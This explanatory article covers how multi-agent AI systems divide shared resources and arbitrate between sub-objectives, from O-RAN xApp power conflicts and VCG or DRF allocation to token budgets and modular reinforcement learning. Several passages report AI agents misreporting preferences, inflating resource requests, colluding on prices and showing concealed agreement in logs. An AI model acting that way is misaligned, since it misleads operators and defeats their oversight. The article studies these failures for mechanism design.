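# How multi-agent AI systems with separate sub-objectives share resources and settle conflicts

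## What is a shared-resource trade-off between agents, and what would settle it?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs that each observe, decide and act in one shared setting. Often the programs have separate goals but draw on the same money, computing time, bandwidth, files or equipment, so what one takes leaves less for the rest. The builders then need a rule for dividing the resource that works even while the programs' goals differ.

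In a mobile network, for example, control programs can conflict over a transmitter's power. Open RAN is a way of building the radio side of a network (the masts and the software that runs them) so that the operator can install control programs, called xApps, from several firms. One xApp saves energy by turning a transmitter down, while another turns the same transmitter up to keep calls connected as phones move between cells. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, simulated this conflict with four base stations and a hundred phones. The energy xApp set the power to 3 dBm, about two thousandths of a watt, and the call-quality xApp then requested 50 dBm, or a hundred watts.

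A transmitter runs at one power level at a time, so someone or something has to choose it. Neither xApp has malfunctioned. The operator cares about both the electricity bill and dropped calls, but each xApp handles only one of these concerns, and neither specifies how much energy it is worth using to prevent a dropped call. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from this missing information.

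### The basic terms

An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts towards a goal. In recent systems it is often a language model whose written instructions assign it a role, such as planner or reviewer. A module is a part of a single agent that has its own goal or reward and proposes actions for the whole agent. A sub-objective is the goal of one agent or module, as distinct from the goal of the whole system. Saying that an xApp "wants" low power means only that low power scores well on its sub-objective.

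A shared resource is something that several agents need, where one agent's use leaves less for the others. *Issues in Multiagent Resource Allocation*, a mid-2000s survey by Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues, separates resources that agents can divide, such as electricity, from indivisible ones. Several agents can use some indivisible resources together, such as a network connection, but only one agent can have others, such as an item of clothing. A power setting doesn't fit neatly into either category, because two xApps can't each take a portion of it, but it can take many values between 3 and 50.

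Arbitration is the rule or component that turns competing proposals into one decision. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, built an arbiter for nearly the same conflict, between an energy xApp and one for coverage and data speed. It chooses a blend of the two requested power levels by scoring each possible blend with a formula in which the operator sets the weight on energy. The exchange rate therefore comes from outside both xApps. Letting the latest request stand is also an arbitration rule, though an operator may end up with it by never choosing another.

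### Why split a system at all

A single program that pursued the operator's full goal, with the exchange rate written in, would leave much less to arbitrate. *QACM* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) describes such a combined program as the common answer to conflicts between xApps, but explains that operators may not want a black box from one supplier that they cannot easily replace in part. Separate xApps could instead share their data and decide jointly, but this adds computation to a controller that must act within a second, and it fails if the firms refuse to share. Running separate programs can also reduce performance. *QACM* cites an earlier study in which data throughput fell by about half when an energy-saving program and a throughput-maximising program ran together.

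In many multi-agent systems, no component knows every agent's abilities, constraints and goals, and collecting that knowledge may be undesirable even where it is possible. Wagner, Shapiro and colleagues (1999), in *Multi-Level Conflict in Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledge that a central planner with this knowledge could in principle prevent conflict. Without it, agents decide locally and exchange promises, which sometimes conflict because they are based on partial knowledge.

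Builders of language-model systems also split them into separate agents so that one agent can challenge another. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a review that compares these systems with older research, describes designs in which one agent drafts a plan and a critic looks for its flaws. The disagreement is deliberate, so an arbiter that ended it too early would defeat the purpose of the design.

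### Three designs

Arbitration is unavoidable when the modules are inside one agent. A robot may have one module for reaching a destination and another for keeping clear of people, but both must use the same wheels. Modules can also conflict over something less visible, such as time. Wagner and colleagues describe an agent with one component that makes commitments to other agents and another that schedules the agent's own work. A promise to deliver a result by noon may take up hours that the scheduler had set aside for something else, and if there isn't enough time for both, the agent fails at one of them.

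In a looser design, one operator assembles separate agents for a common purpose, such as several coding agents working on one set of files. The agents may hold different information and have to communicate, but a single party cares about the combined result and can change the rules. The Open RAN case belongs here because one operator decides which xApps run and which gets priority, although different firms write the xApps and may have commercial reasons to keep their workings private.

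When agents have different owners, such as a buyer and a seller, no party has the authority to accept a loss for one owner in exchange for a larger gain for the other. Experiments on such agents are still relevant to systems with a single operator when they show what a language model does with a private goal, because an operator can give its own agents private goals too.

Builders have more control over an agent's goals when they write its reward formula by hand than when the agent is a language model. In their 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston saw such control as the great difference between programs and people, because a programmer usually has complete control over the incentives of a program module, whereas human motives are complicated. This fairly describes a handwritten reward formula, but Bădică and colleagues point out that a language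 model agent's behaviour derives from a vast body of pre-trained knowledge that nobody can easily inspect. The operator controls the instructions that state the agent's sub-objective, but other things also shape what the agent does.

### Conflicts of goals and conflicts of beliefs

An older and still influential design for agents separates beliefs, the agent's information about the world, from desires, the states of affairs it should bring about. The distinction is useful well beyond that design, because agents can conflict over either.

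The energy xApp and the call-quality xApp have conflicting goals, so they could agree on the effects of every power level and still make opposite requests. Two xApps that both had the operator's full goal could still have conflicting beliefs. For example, one might predict that calls would start to drop below 20 dBm, while the other predicted no trouble until 10 dBm. A trial at 15 dBm would largely settle that disagreement. A rough test for telling the two kinds of conflict apart is to give both agents the same accurate information and see whether they still choose differently. If they do, their goals conflict.

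More evidence can resolve a conflict of beliefs, and averaging two honest estimates of the same quantity is often sensible. In a conflict of goals, evidence and discussion can reveal an option that both agents score higher than the current one. Once no such options remain, the conflict can only be settled by choosing how much weight to give each goal. Averaging the goals is one such choice, and it isn't automatically the right one.

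Real cases mix the two. The arbiter that Almohammedi and colleagues built settles a conflict of goals, but it forecasts the effect of each blend with a simulated copy of the network, which can drift away from the real one. The forecast can then be wrong, and the arbiter can pick a poor setting even when it has the operator's weights exactly right.

### Four tests of an outcome

An allocation is Pareto-efficient when no agent can do better without another doing worse. Formally, if *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the payoff that agent *i* gets from allocation *x*, then *x* is Pareto-efficient when no feasible *y* has *u*ᵢ(*y*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*x*) for every agent and a strict gain for at least one. The joint optimum is the allocation with the highest sum of payoffs. This is a stronger condition than Pareto efficiency, and it requires payoffs in a common unit.

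Pareto-efficiency is a weak requirement, but some systems fail it. In the simulation by Wadud and colleagues, a compromise setting delivered more data per joule than giving priority to the energy xApp, because very low power lets so little data through. It also produced fewer lost connections than giving priority to the call-quality xApp. Simple priority for either program was therefore wasteful on those two measures. Compared with letting the latest request stand, the compromise cut lost connections by about 17 per cent. The simulation covered only one small network, so the size of the gain should be treated with caution.

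Fairness asks how the payoffs are spread. Take ten units of computing time and two agents, one of which earns 3 points per unit and the other 1 point. Three ways of dividing the time look like this:

| Division of the ten units | Payoffs | Total | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the more productive agent | 30 and 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Five units each | 15 and 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2.5 units to the more productive agent, 7.5 to the other | 7.5 and 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

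All three are Pareto-efficient, so that test doesn't distinguish between them. The top row is the joint optimum, which Chevaleyre and colleagues would call the utilitarian choice. The bottom row is the egalitarian choice, because it leaves the worst-off agent better off than the other rows do. When the agents have different owners, this is fairness in the ordinary sense. Fairness is harder to justify between modules of one machine, since an energy-saving program suffers nothing when it loses. The better reason to care about it there is that the operator included each sub-objective for some purpose, and an allocation that leaves one at zero has probably dropped something the operator needed.

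An outcome is stable if no agent would gain by departing from it and it would survive small changes, such as a new arrival or a modest rise in demand. A transmitter that follows the latest request is far from stable, because each xApp has a reason to overwrite the other for as long as both are running. Wagner and colleagues reason through a subtler failure, in which self-interested agents that are short of resources reserve them early, before they know what they will use. Each reservation makes sense for the agent that makes it, but across the system reserved resources stand idle, prices rise, and nobody is satisfied with the outcome. As a remedy, they discuss letting an agent cancel a reservation for a penalty smaller than the reservation's full cost, which gives it a reason to release early what it will not use.

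A settlement is open if an outside observer can still see the disagreement that remains. The literature on allocation has no agreed measure of this. The closest work tries to design rules under which agents gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. Chevaleyre and colleagues name this among the main objectives of mechanism design, the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired result to the rules. Openness matters most to whoever supervises the system. If an operator can see that the call-quality xApp loses nine times in ten, they can change the weights. A steady power level alone would give them no reason to look.

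### Resolved, contained and concealed disagreement

When a system of agents arrives at one decision, the disagreement behind it may be in any of three conditions.

A shared-resource trade-off is resolved if each agent would now choose the agreed outcome on its own. For example, two planning agents disagree about which server to rent, then find that the cheaper one can handle the load, and each would now choose it independently.

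A trade-off is contained if a rule lets the system act even though the agents' goals or estimates still differ. For example, a transmitter runs at 25 dBm while one xApp would still set it to 3 dBm and the other to 50 dBm.

A trade-off is concealed if the agents still disagree but their statements or the record show agreement. For example, a reviewing agent might write "approved" in the shared log but reject the change if asked in private.

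When agents' goals truly conflict, containment may be the best result available. Researchers who study human organisations have found firms living with contained conflicts for years, and call this quasi-resolution of conflict. Concealment is the condition to worry about, and measures of efficiency, fairness and stability can all miss it, since an allocation can score well on each even when the agents' logged positions differ from what they would choose. Detecting concealment requires comparing an agent's public position with what it would do alone. This is easy for an xApp with a fixed formula, which can be run without its rival to see what it requests. It is harder for a language model, because its private answer is also generated text and can vary with the wording of the question.

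### Where the question came from

The Contract Net Protocol of 1980, an early landmark, lets a distributed system divide its work without a fixed plan. One program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards a contract. Over the next decade, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence came to distinguish two problems, both of which the term "multi-agent" now covers. In distributed problem solving, a single designer can set every agent's preferences in advance. In what the researchers then called multi-agent systems, the agents come from different designers, so anyone trying to coordinate them can choose only the rules for how they interact.

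Coordination theory addresses similar questions through the study of work. In *What is Coordination Theory and How Can It Help Design Cooperative Work*, Malone and Crowston (1990) looked for principles to help people build software for groups. In a survey four years later, they defined coordination as managing the dependencies between activities and treated a shared resource as one kind of dependency, whether the parties are people or programs. Three workers who need the same machine can use it in order of arrival, follow a priority order, keep to preassigned slots, bid against each other or ask a manager to decide. Computer systems use versions of all these methods.

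Language models have revived the question. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) explicitly link today's systems to the Contract Net and coordination theory, and argue that current protocols let agents connect but do little to govern how much each may consume. They describe a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days, costing $47,000. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping rule. This could have happened without any disagreement between the two agents, and money is a shared resource even when it isn't part of any agent's goal.

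Some specialists doubt that the new systems are multi-agent in the older sense. Bădică and colleagues report the criticism that many of them lack real autonomy and social interaction, partly because developers tune language models to answer a user rather than to deal with other agents. This matters for conflicts over resources because a language model whose only sub-objective is a sentence in its instructions may drop it after two rounds of polite objection, and the result would look just like a settlement. An xApp, by contrast, will keep requesting low power for as long as it runs.

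## By what rules can a resource be divided among agents with different goals?

Suppose two agents, A and B, share 100 units of computing time. A's payoff from *x* units is 8√*x*, and B's payoff from *y* units is 6√*y*. Both agents have diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. A gets a third more than B from the same amount. An operator could favour A for that reason, or give B extra units to compensate. The standard rules for dividing a resource give different splits.

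### Six rules for the same 100 units

A central planner can weight each agent's payoff and pick the split with the highest weighted sum. With equal weights, it keeps moving units to whichever agent would gain more from the next one, until their gains are equal. The next unit adds about 4/√*x* to A's payoff and 3/√*y* to B's, and these are equal when A has 64 units and B has 36. The payoffs are then also 64 and 36, and their total of 100 is the joint optimum. The planner has to know both payoff formulas, and somebody has to choose the weights.

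Fixed priority needs much less information. If A goes first, it takes all 100 units because its payoff never stops rising, so A gets a payoff of 80 and B gets 0. If B goes first, A gets 0 and B gets 60. Priority makes more sense when the top agent needs only a limited amount, as with a safety check that runs for a few seconds and then frees the processor.

A coordinator can use prices to reach the planner's split without collecting the agents' formulas. It announces a price per unit, and each agent replies with the amount it would buy. The coordinator raises the price if the requests total more than 100 units and lowers it if they total less. At a price of 1, A asks for 16 units and B for 9, which leaves 75 unused. At 0.25, they ask for 256 and 144, which is 300 too many. At 0.5, they ask for 64 and 36, which add up to 100, so the coordinator can stop. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource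 Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves a general version of this result, which it credits to Frank Kelly. The market reaches the highest total payoff if payoffs rise smoothly without increasing returns and every agent takes the price as given.

That result assumes that the agents can afford what they ask for. Suppose the operator gives each agent a budget of 10 that it can spend only on this resource. Both agents then spend their whole budget and get 50 units each at a price of 0.2. Setting the budgets is therefore another way to set the weights.

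An auction lets the agents' bids determine the price. If the operator sells all 100 units as one lot, A is willing to pay up to 80 and B up to 60. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so A gets everything for 60. Giving A priority would produce the same allocation. B gets nothing in the auction because the lot is too big. If the units were split into ten lots of ten, each going to the agent that would gain more from it, A would get six lots and B four, for a total payoff of 99.9.

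Auctions also depend on honest bids and competition. When agents compete for a job and the winner is paid what it asked for, a rational agent asks for more than its cost, as *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) explains. A buyer that must pay its own bid has an incentive to bid less than the item is worth to it. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested markets among language-model agents with similar abilities but different running costs. Imperfect competition left the agents enough profit to keep taking part, but the market collapsed in a synthetic test without competition.

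Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the split that maximises the product of the agents' gains over their no-deal payoffs, meaning what each would get if they failed to agree. If both would get zero, the product is 8√*x* × 6√*y*, or 48√(*xy*), which is highest at 50 units each. The 8 and the 6 don't affect where the maximum falls, which is useful when nobody knows how to compare the units of the agents' payoffs. If a programmer doubled B's formula to 12√*y*, the highest-sum split would move from 64/36 to about 31/69, but the Nash split would stay at 50/50. The Nash split does depend on the no-deal payoffs. If A could get a payoff of 20 elsewhere, the split would be about 60/40.

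The max-min rule makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. Here it equalises the payoffs at 48 by giving 36 units to A and 64 to B. Because the rule compares the two payoffs, doubling B's payoff formula would change this split as well.

| Rule | Units for A and B | Payoffs | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for A | 100 and 0 | 80 and 0 | 80 |
| Highest sum, or a price of 0.5 | 64 and 36 | 64 and 36 | 100 |
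| Nash bargaining, zero for no deal | 50 and 50 | 56.6 and 42.4 | 99 |
| Max-min | 36 and 64 | 48 and 48 | 96 |

### Choosing a rule means choosing between the goals

Every split in the table is Pareto-efficient, and a planner could produce each one by changing the weights it gives to A's and B's payoffs. Equal weights give 64/36. Weighting B's payoff 1.33 times as heavily as A's gives 50/50, and weighting it 1.78 times as heavily gives 36/64. Giving A priority is the same as giving B's payoff no weight.

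An operator who picks max-min is judging how much each agent's payoff matters, even if the rule sounds neutral. At 36/64, moving one more unit to A would raise A's payoff by about 0.67 and lower B's by about 0.38, so refusing that move treats a point for B as worth at least 1.78 points for A. That may be right if B checks for safety problems and A only speeds things up, but the operator would need a reason of this kind from outside the payoff formulas.

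The totals in the last three rows differ by only 4 per cent, while A's allocation ranges from 36 units to 64. An operator who monitored only total payoff could therefore switch between these rules and barely notice the change in A's allocation.

### What agents gain by acting strategically

So far the agents have reported their payoffs honestly and ignored their own effect on the price, but each rule gives them some reason to do otherwise. Under the equal-weight planner, if A claimed a payoff of 12√*x*, it would get 80 units and its true payoff would rise from 64 to 71.6. Under max-min, A would gain by understating its payoff. If it claimed only 4√*x*, it would get 69 units rather than 36. Neither claim would change the division under Nash bargaining, which ignores the scale of a payoff, but an agent could still exaggerate what it would get without a deal.

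Agents can also act strategically in a market without making false claims. In the version that Johari and Tsitsiklis analyse, each agent bids a payment and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. If A and B both took the price as given, A would bid 32 and B 18, which gives the 64/36 split again. But A's bid is well over half of the total, so lowering it lowers the price. If B stayed at 18 and A cut its bid to 25, A would get 58 units. Its payoff from the resource would fall by 3, but it would pay 7 less.

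B can make the same calculation. The bids settle at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent would gain by changing its own bid alone. For a resource of size *C*, an agent with payoff *U* and share *d* then bids as if the next unit were worth *U*′(*d*)(1 − *d*/*C*) to it rather than *U*′(*d*), its true value. The discount is larger for the agent with the larger share, so A holds back more than B. In the example, the condition is

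(4/√*x*)(1 − *x*/100) = (3/√*y*)(1 − *y*/100),

and it gives A about 54.8 units and B about 45.2. The price falls by half, from 0.50 to 0.24, but the total payoff only falls from 100 to 99.6.

Johari and Tsitsiklis prove that the total payoff at the equilibrium is at least 75 per cent of the best possible total. In the worst case, one agent gains 1 point per unit and many others gain about half a point per unit. The total would be highest if the first agent got everything, but it lowers its bid so much that it gets only half. The total payoff is then ½ + ½ × ½, or three quarters of the best possible total.

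The bound assumes that at least two agents share the resource, since a single bidder would keep cutting its payment towards zero. It also assumes that payoffs and payments are in the same unit. Each payoff must rise smoothly with the allocation, have no increasing returns and start at zero or above. Many computing jobs don't meet these conditions, because a program that needs 80 gigabytes of memory may be useless with 79. The theorem covers only bids that have settled at equilibrium, and it limits the total loss but not any one agent's loss.

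### Payments that reward honesty

Groves payments remove an agent's reason to misreport. In the best-known version, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, each agent reports its payoff formula and the planner picks the split with the highest total reported payoff. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

With honest reports, the split is 64/36. Without A, B would have had all 100 units and a payoff of 60. B's payoff is 36 instead, so A pays 24. Without B, A would have had a payoff of 80 rather than 64, so B pays 16. After paying, A keeps 40 and B keeps 20.

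If A now claims 12√*x*, it gets 80 units and a payoff of 71.6, but B's payoff drops to 26.8 and A's charge rises to 33.2. A keeps 38.4, which is less than it would have kept by telling the truth. No other lie would leave A better off either. A's payoff after the charge is its own payoff plus B's reported payoff, minus a fixed 60 that A can't influence. A therefore does best when the planner maximises the sum of A's true payoff and B's reported payoff, which the planner does when A reports truthfully. The second-price auction is a special case of this rule, with a single item.

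However, the payments are large. In the example, they take 40 of the 100 points the agents earn from the resource. The operator can't simply refund each agent's payment, because that would remove the incentive to be honest. The planner also has to solve the allocation problem once with all the agents and then again with each agent left out in turn. The agents can still gain by colluding. If A and B both halved their claims, the split would stay at 64/36 but their payments would fall to 12 and 8.

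*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that language models acting as pricing agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Simpler learning programs had already done the same.

### Does misreporting matter when one operator builds every agent?

If the operator wrote each agent's payoff as a formula, it can read the formula instead of asking the agent. Honest reporting becomes an issue when the operator can't see the payoff, which can happen with programs from outside suppliers. It also becomes an issue when an agent's reports have been optimised to win resources. This can happen when an operator trains an agent only on the agent's own sub-objective, because training will reinforce inflated requests if they bring in more computing time.

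A common owner doesn't prevent this among people. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 per cent of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to raise the figure, because they had their own work to finish and the rule rewarded them for wasting the company's processors.

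The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules that pair participants according to their stated preferences. The agents misreported their preferences extensively under a rule that rewarded it, and rules that make honesty the best strategy worked better on them than on humans. But *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) ran a single-item VCG auction, where honesty is always the best strategy, and found that truthfulness depended on the model. An operator therefore can't assume that a language model will be honest just because honesty is provably its best strategy.

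Payments also work only if they affect agents' choices. A charge of 24 points affects a handwritten program only if its formula subtracts the charge, and a language model only if its choices respond to points. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that VCG fails for language-model agents because what they value depends on the prompt. This claim deserves some caution because the argument relies on an agent's payoff changing with the prompt, and VCG was meant only for agents with a fixed payoff. Still, if rewording the instructions changes an agent's request, the operator may be unable to tell which request reflects the intended sub-objective.

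An agent can also misjudge how much it needs without lying. This is a conflict of beliefs, which neither payments nor penalties for lying will fix. Measuring what the agent actually uses is a better remedy.

### Several resources at once

Computing jobs usually need processors, memory and other resources together, in different proportions. Giving each user an equal share of every resource would leave some idle, since a user whose jobs need mostly memory can't use all its processors. Ghodsi and colleagues designed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) for this problem. DRF calculates what fraction of each resource a user takes, calls the largest of these fractions the user's dominant share, and applies the max-min rule to the dominant shares.

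In one example, two users share 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so user 1's dominant resource is memory. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, which is 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so user 2's dominant resource is processors.

The scheduler repeatedly gives the next task to the user with the smaller dominant share. Suppose it starts with user 2:

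| Next task goes to | User 1's dominant share | User 2's dominant share | Processors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |
| User 1 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 |
| User 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 |
| User 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 |
| User 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 |

User 1 ends up with 3 processors and 12 gigabytes, and user 2 with 6 processors and 2 gigabytes. Both have two thirds of their dominant resource. All the processors are busy, while 4 gigabytes of memory remain free.

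Ghodsi and colleagues compare this with a market in which both users start with half of everything and trade. For jobs like these, the market reaches the same allocation as the Nash product. It uses all the memory as well as all the processors, and gives user 1 about 91 per cent of the memory and user 2 about 55 per cent of the processors. But user 2 can run more tasks by falsely claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task instead of 1, which raises its share of the processors to 60 per cent. Under DRF, the same lie would still leave it with two tasks.

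DRF also guarantees each of *n* users at least 1/*n* of some resource, so nobody does worse than with a private cluster of 1/*n* the size. Simpler rules can leave a user worse off than that. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a rule that adds up each user's percentage shares of all resources and equalises the sums. On a cluster with 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory, it gives one of two users 43 per cent of each resource, less than the 50 per cent that user would get from half the cluster.

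*Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness* (2025) describes DRF as widely adopted in computing clusters. The rule suits that setting because users need resources in fairly fixed proportions, and a scheduler can measure what they consume. DRF does not take a task's value into account. This removes one opportunity for agents to exaggerate, but an urgent security fix and a routine report get equal dominant shares unless the operator adds weights.

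### Budgets for language-model agents

Language-model agents share a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes and providers charge for. Few systems use a market to divide this budget. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current systems control spending with thresholds, trained controllers or hard limits on loops, and lists auctions among possible extensions.

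In Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts framework, a parent agent can give its child agents budgets for tokens, web searches or money, but for each resource these budgets can't add up to more than its own. The parent first holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15 per cent, then divides the rest equally, in proportion to the estimated difficulty of each task, or by negotiation. With 100,000 tokens, a 10 per cent reserve and three tasks with difficulty weights of 4, 3 and 2, the proportional split is 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. When an agent finishes early, its unspent tokens go into a pool that the others can draw on.

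In the negotiated version, agents request budgets and a coordinator caps the requests to limit over-claiming. Relying on requests brings back the problem of misreporting, and a cap is a blunt remedy because it can also restrict an honest agent with a hard task.

In the largest of Ye and Tan's four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, the pair used 90 per cent fewer tokens than with no token limit and up to six rounds, but the success rate fell from 60 to 53 per cent. They report that this drop isn't statistically significant, but with 70 problems the test could easily miss a real loss of that size. The agents also received running updates on their token use, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the token limit from the effects of the updates and the lower round limit.

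A second experiment gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents. The budgets the parent handed out never exceeded its own, but one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can act only between calls to the model, because a call's token use is known only after it ends. In the split above, an overrun of that size would use up the whole reserve, and if the other two agents used their full budgets, the total would reach 106,000. To keep the children within their budgets, the system has to cap the length of every reply and refuse any call that could use more tokens than are left.

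In one of the other two experiments, agents drafting crisis messages used 23 per cent fewer tokens under a contract, with no significant change in quality. In the other, a contract that allowed more reasoning and time raised the success rate on 50 logic puzzles from 70 to 86 per cent.

*BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies the budget earlier, to decide which agents exist. It ranks the available models by strength and chooses an affordable team by solving an integer programme, an optimisation problem in whole numbers. The programme maximises a weighted sum whose weights give the strongest models fixed priority. The weakest model has a weight of 1, and each stronger model has a weight larger than the combined weight of any affordable group of weaker ones. Suppose the budget is 10, a strong model costs 4 and a weak one costs 1. Ten weak models would score 10, so the strong model's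 weight is 11, and the best team has two strong models and two weak ones.

A trained policy then chooses whether the team works in sequence, in parallel, in a loop with a critic, or under a planner. Its training reward penalises overspending and gives a bonus for saving money, but only when the answer is correct. On a set of Python problems, BAMAS solved 82.6 per cent at 86 per cent less cost than a well-known framework that solved 82.2 per cent. That comparison is somewhat favourable to BAMAS, since the saving was about half against two strong models run in sequence, which solved 80.8 per cent. On school mathematics problems, the saving was only 12 per cent for nearly the same accuracy. Overspending was rare, at no more than 3 per cent of tasks in any setting. It occurred because the programme relies on estimates of how many tokens each call will use.

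Neither project gave its agents conflicting sub-objectives. The coder and the reviewer share the goal of working code, and every model in a BAMAS team works on the same problem. The experiments therefore show that a system can limit total spending, but they don't test how to divide a budget between agents with different goals. BAMAS does show one way a budget can affect disagreement. When the budget was tight, its policy strongly favoured the line and parallel arrangements, which have no critic whose job is to object.

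## When several modules control one agent, which of them decides?

Modules with different goals can split a robot's battery or computing time, but the robot can make only one move at a time, so the scarce resource is its next action. Most research on this problem uses modules trained by reinforcement learning, because they assign a number to every action and an arbiter can compare the numbers.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gets a numerical reward after each one. It learns an action value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81. A program with a single goal can take the action with the highest *Q*. In modular reinforcement learning, each module has its own reward and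 learns its own *Q*-values, so an arbiter has to use several sets of *Q*-values to choose one action.

### Rules for picking the action

Suppose a robot can go left, down the middle or right. There is food on the left, with a predator close by, and two modules value the actions like this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food module | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Safety module | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Sum | 10 | 14 | 10 |

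The designer can rank the modules. Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, an influential design for mobile robots, works roughly this way. Several of its modules could each run the robot alone, and some override others. If safety ranks above food, the robot goes right, whatever the food module's values are. The middle is 3 points worse than right for the safety module and 7 points better for the food module, but a ranking provides no way to weigh that loss against that gain.

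The arbiter could instead follow the module with the highest single value. Here both modules have a 10, so the robot goes to one extreme or the other. Under this rule, a module with high values everywhere wins even when it has little at stake. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) drew on Brooks's design but made the modules compete for control. Humphrys developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1997). In W-learning, the module with the most to lose decides. If the food module's values were 100, 99 and 98, it would lose only 2 points if the robot went right, while the safety module would lose 10 if the robot went left, so the safety module would decide. With the values in the table, each module would lose 10 if the other decided, so they tie. The middle can't win, because neither module proposes it.

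Sprague and Ballard's 2003 rule adds up the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Here that is the middle, with a sum of 14 against 10. The rule is the equal-weight planner from the previous section applied to one action at a time, and it can choose a compromise that is no module's favourite.

But the compromise depends on how each module's rewards are scaled. If a programmer multiplies the food module's rewards by ten, its values become 100, 70 and 0. The sums are then 100, 77 and 10, and the robot goes left. The middle wins only if the multiplier is between about 0.43 and 2.33. The food module on its own would behave as before, since multiplying its values by ten doesn't change their order. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier researchers rarely ran into this problem because the same team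 wrote all the modules and gave them comparable rewards. The problem arises when somebody combines modules written by different people.

### Why modules overestimate the future

Even when rewards are comparable, an arbiter that receives each module's *Q*-values and maximises their sum can choose poorly. Russell and Zimdars (2003) analysed this design in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that the quality of the result depends on how the modules learn.

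After each step, a learning module moves its estimate of the value of the action just taken towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two common methods calculate that future value differently. Q-learning uses the next action the module rates highest, while Sarsa (named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action) uses the next action the agent actually takes. The difference is often small for a program that chooses all its own actions, but it can matter more for a module that other modules can overrule, because the agent may not take the action it rates highest.

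Suppose the robot can stop at a shelter worth 6 points to each module, or carry on to a fork. At the fork, turning left is worth 10 to food and 0 to safety, and turning right is worth 0 to food and 10 to safety. With Q-learning and no discounting, the food module's value for the fork is 10, which assumes a left turn, and the safety module's value is also 10, which assumes a right turn. These add up to 20, against 12 for the shelter, so the robot carries on, but it can turn only one way and collects 10 in total.

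Sarsa repairs this. If the robot turns left half the time, each module learns that the fork is worth 5. If it always turns left, they learn 10 and 0. The sum is 10 in either case, so the arbiter chooses the shelter. The general reason is that, for any fixed way of acting, the modules' expected rewards add up to the expected total reward, whereas their separate maximums need not:

Σᵢ maxₐ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≥ maxₐ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*).

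In local Q-learning, each module learns as if its own best action will be taken next, but the robot can take only one action for all the modules. Russell and Zimdars show that with Sarsa modules the whole agent reaches the best policy for the summed reward. They take that sum as the goal, which the designer set when choosing the rewards.

The design also makes learning easier when each module needs only some of the information about the agent's situation. Simpkins and Isbell describe a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that has to find food and avoid a wolf. A single program that tracks all three positions must learn about 25³, or 15,625, situations. A food module and a wolf module must each learn about only 625, because each tracks the rabbit and one other position.

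### Can an arbiter avoid depending on scale?

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no arbiter can meet every reasonable condition. Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument, which treats the modules as voters and the agent's action as the winner of an election. It adapts Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can satisfy a short list of apparently modest requirements. The conditions for an arbiter are these:

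| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for any set of modules | Multiplying the modules' values together, which goes wrong when some are negative |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers an action, the agent takes it | Picking an action at random |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The choice between two actions doesn't depend on a third | Rescaling each module's values to run from 0 to 1, then adding them |
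| Scale invariance | Multiplying one module's values by a constant changes nothing | Adding the raw values |
| Non-dictatorship | No module gets its way every time | Fixed priority |

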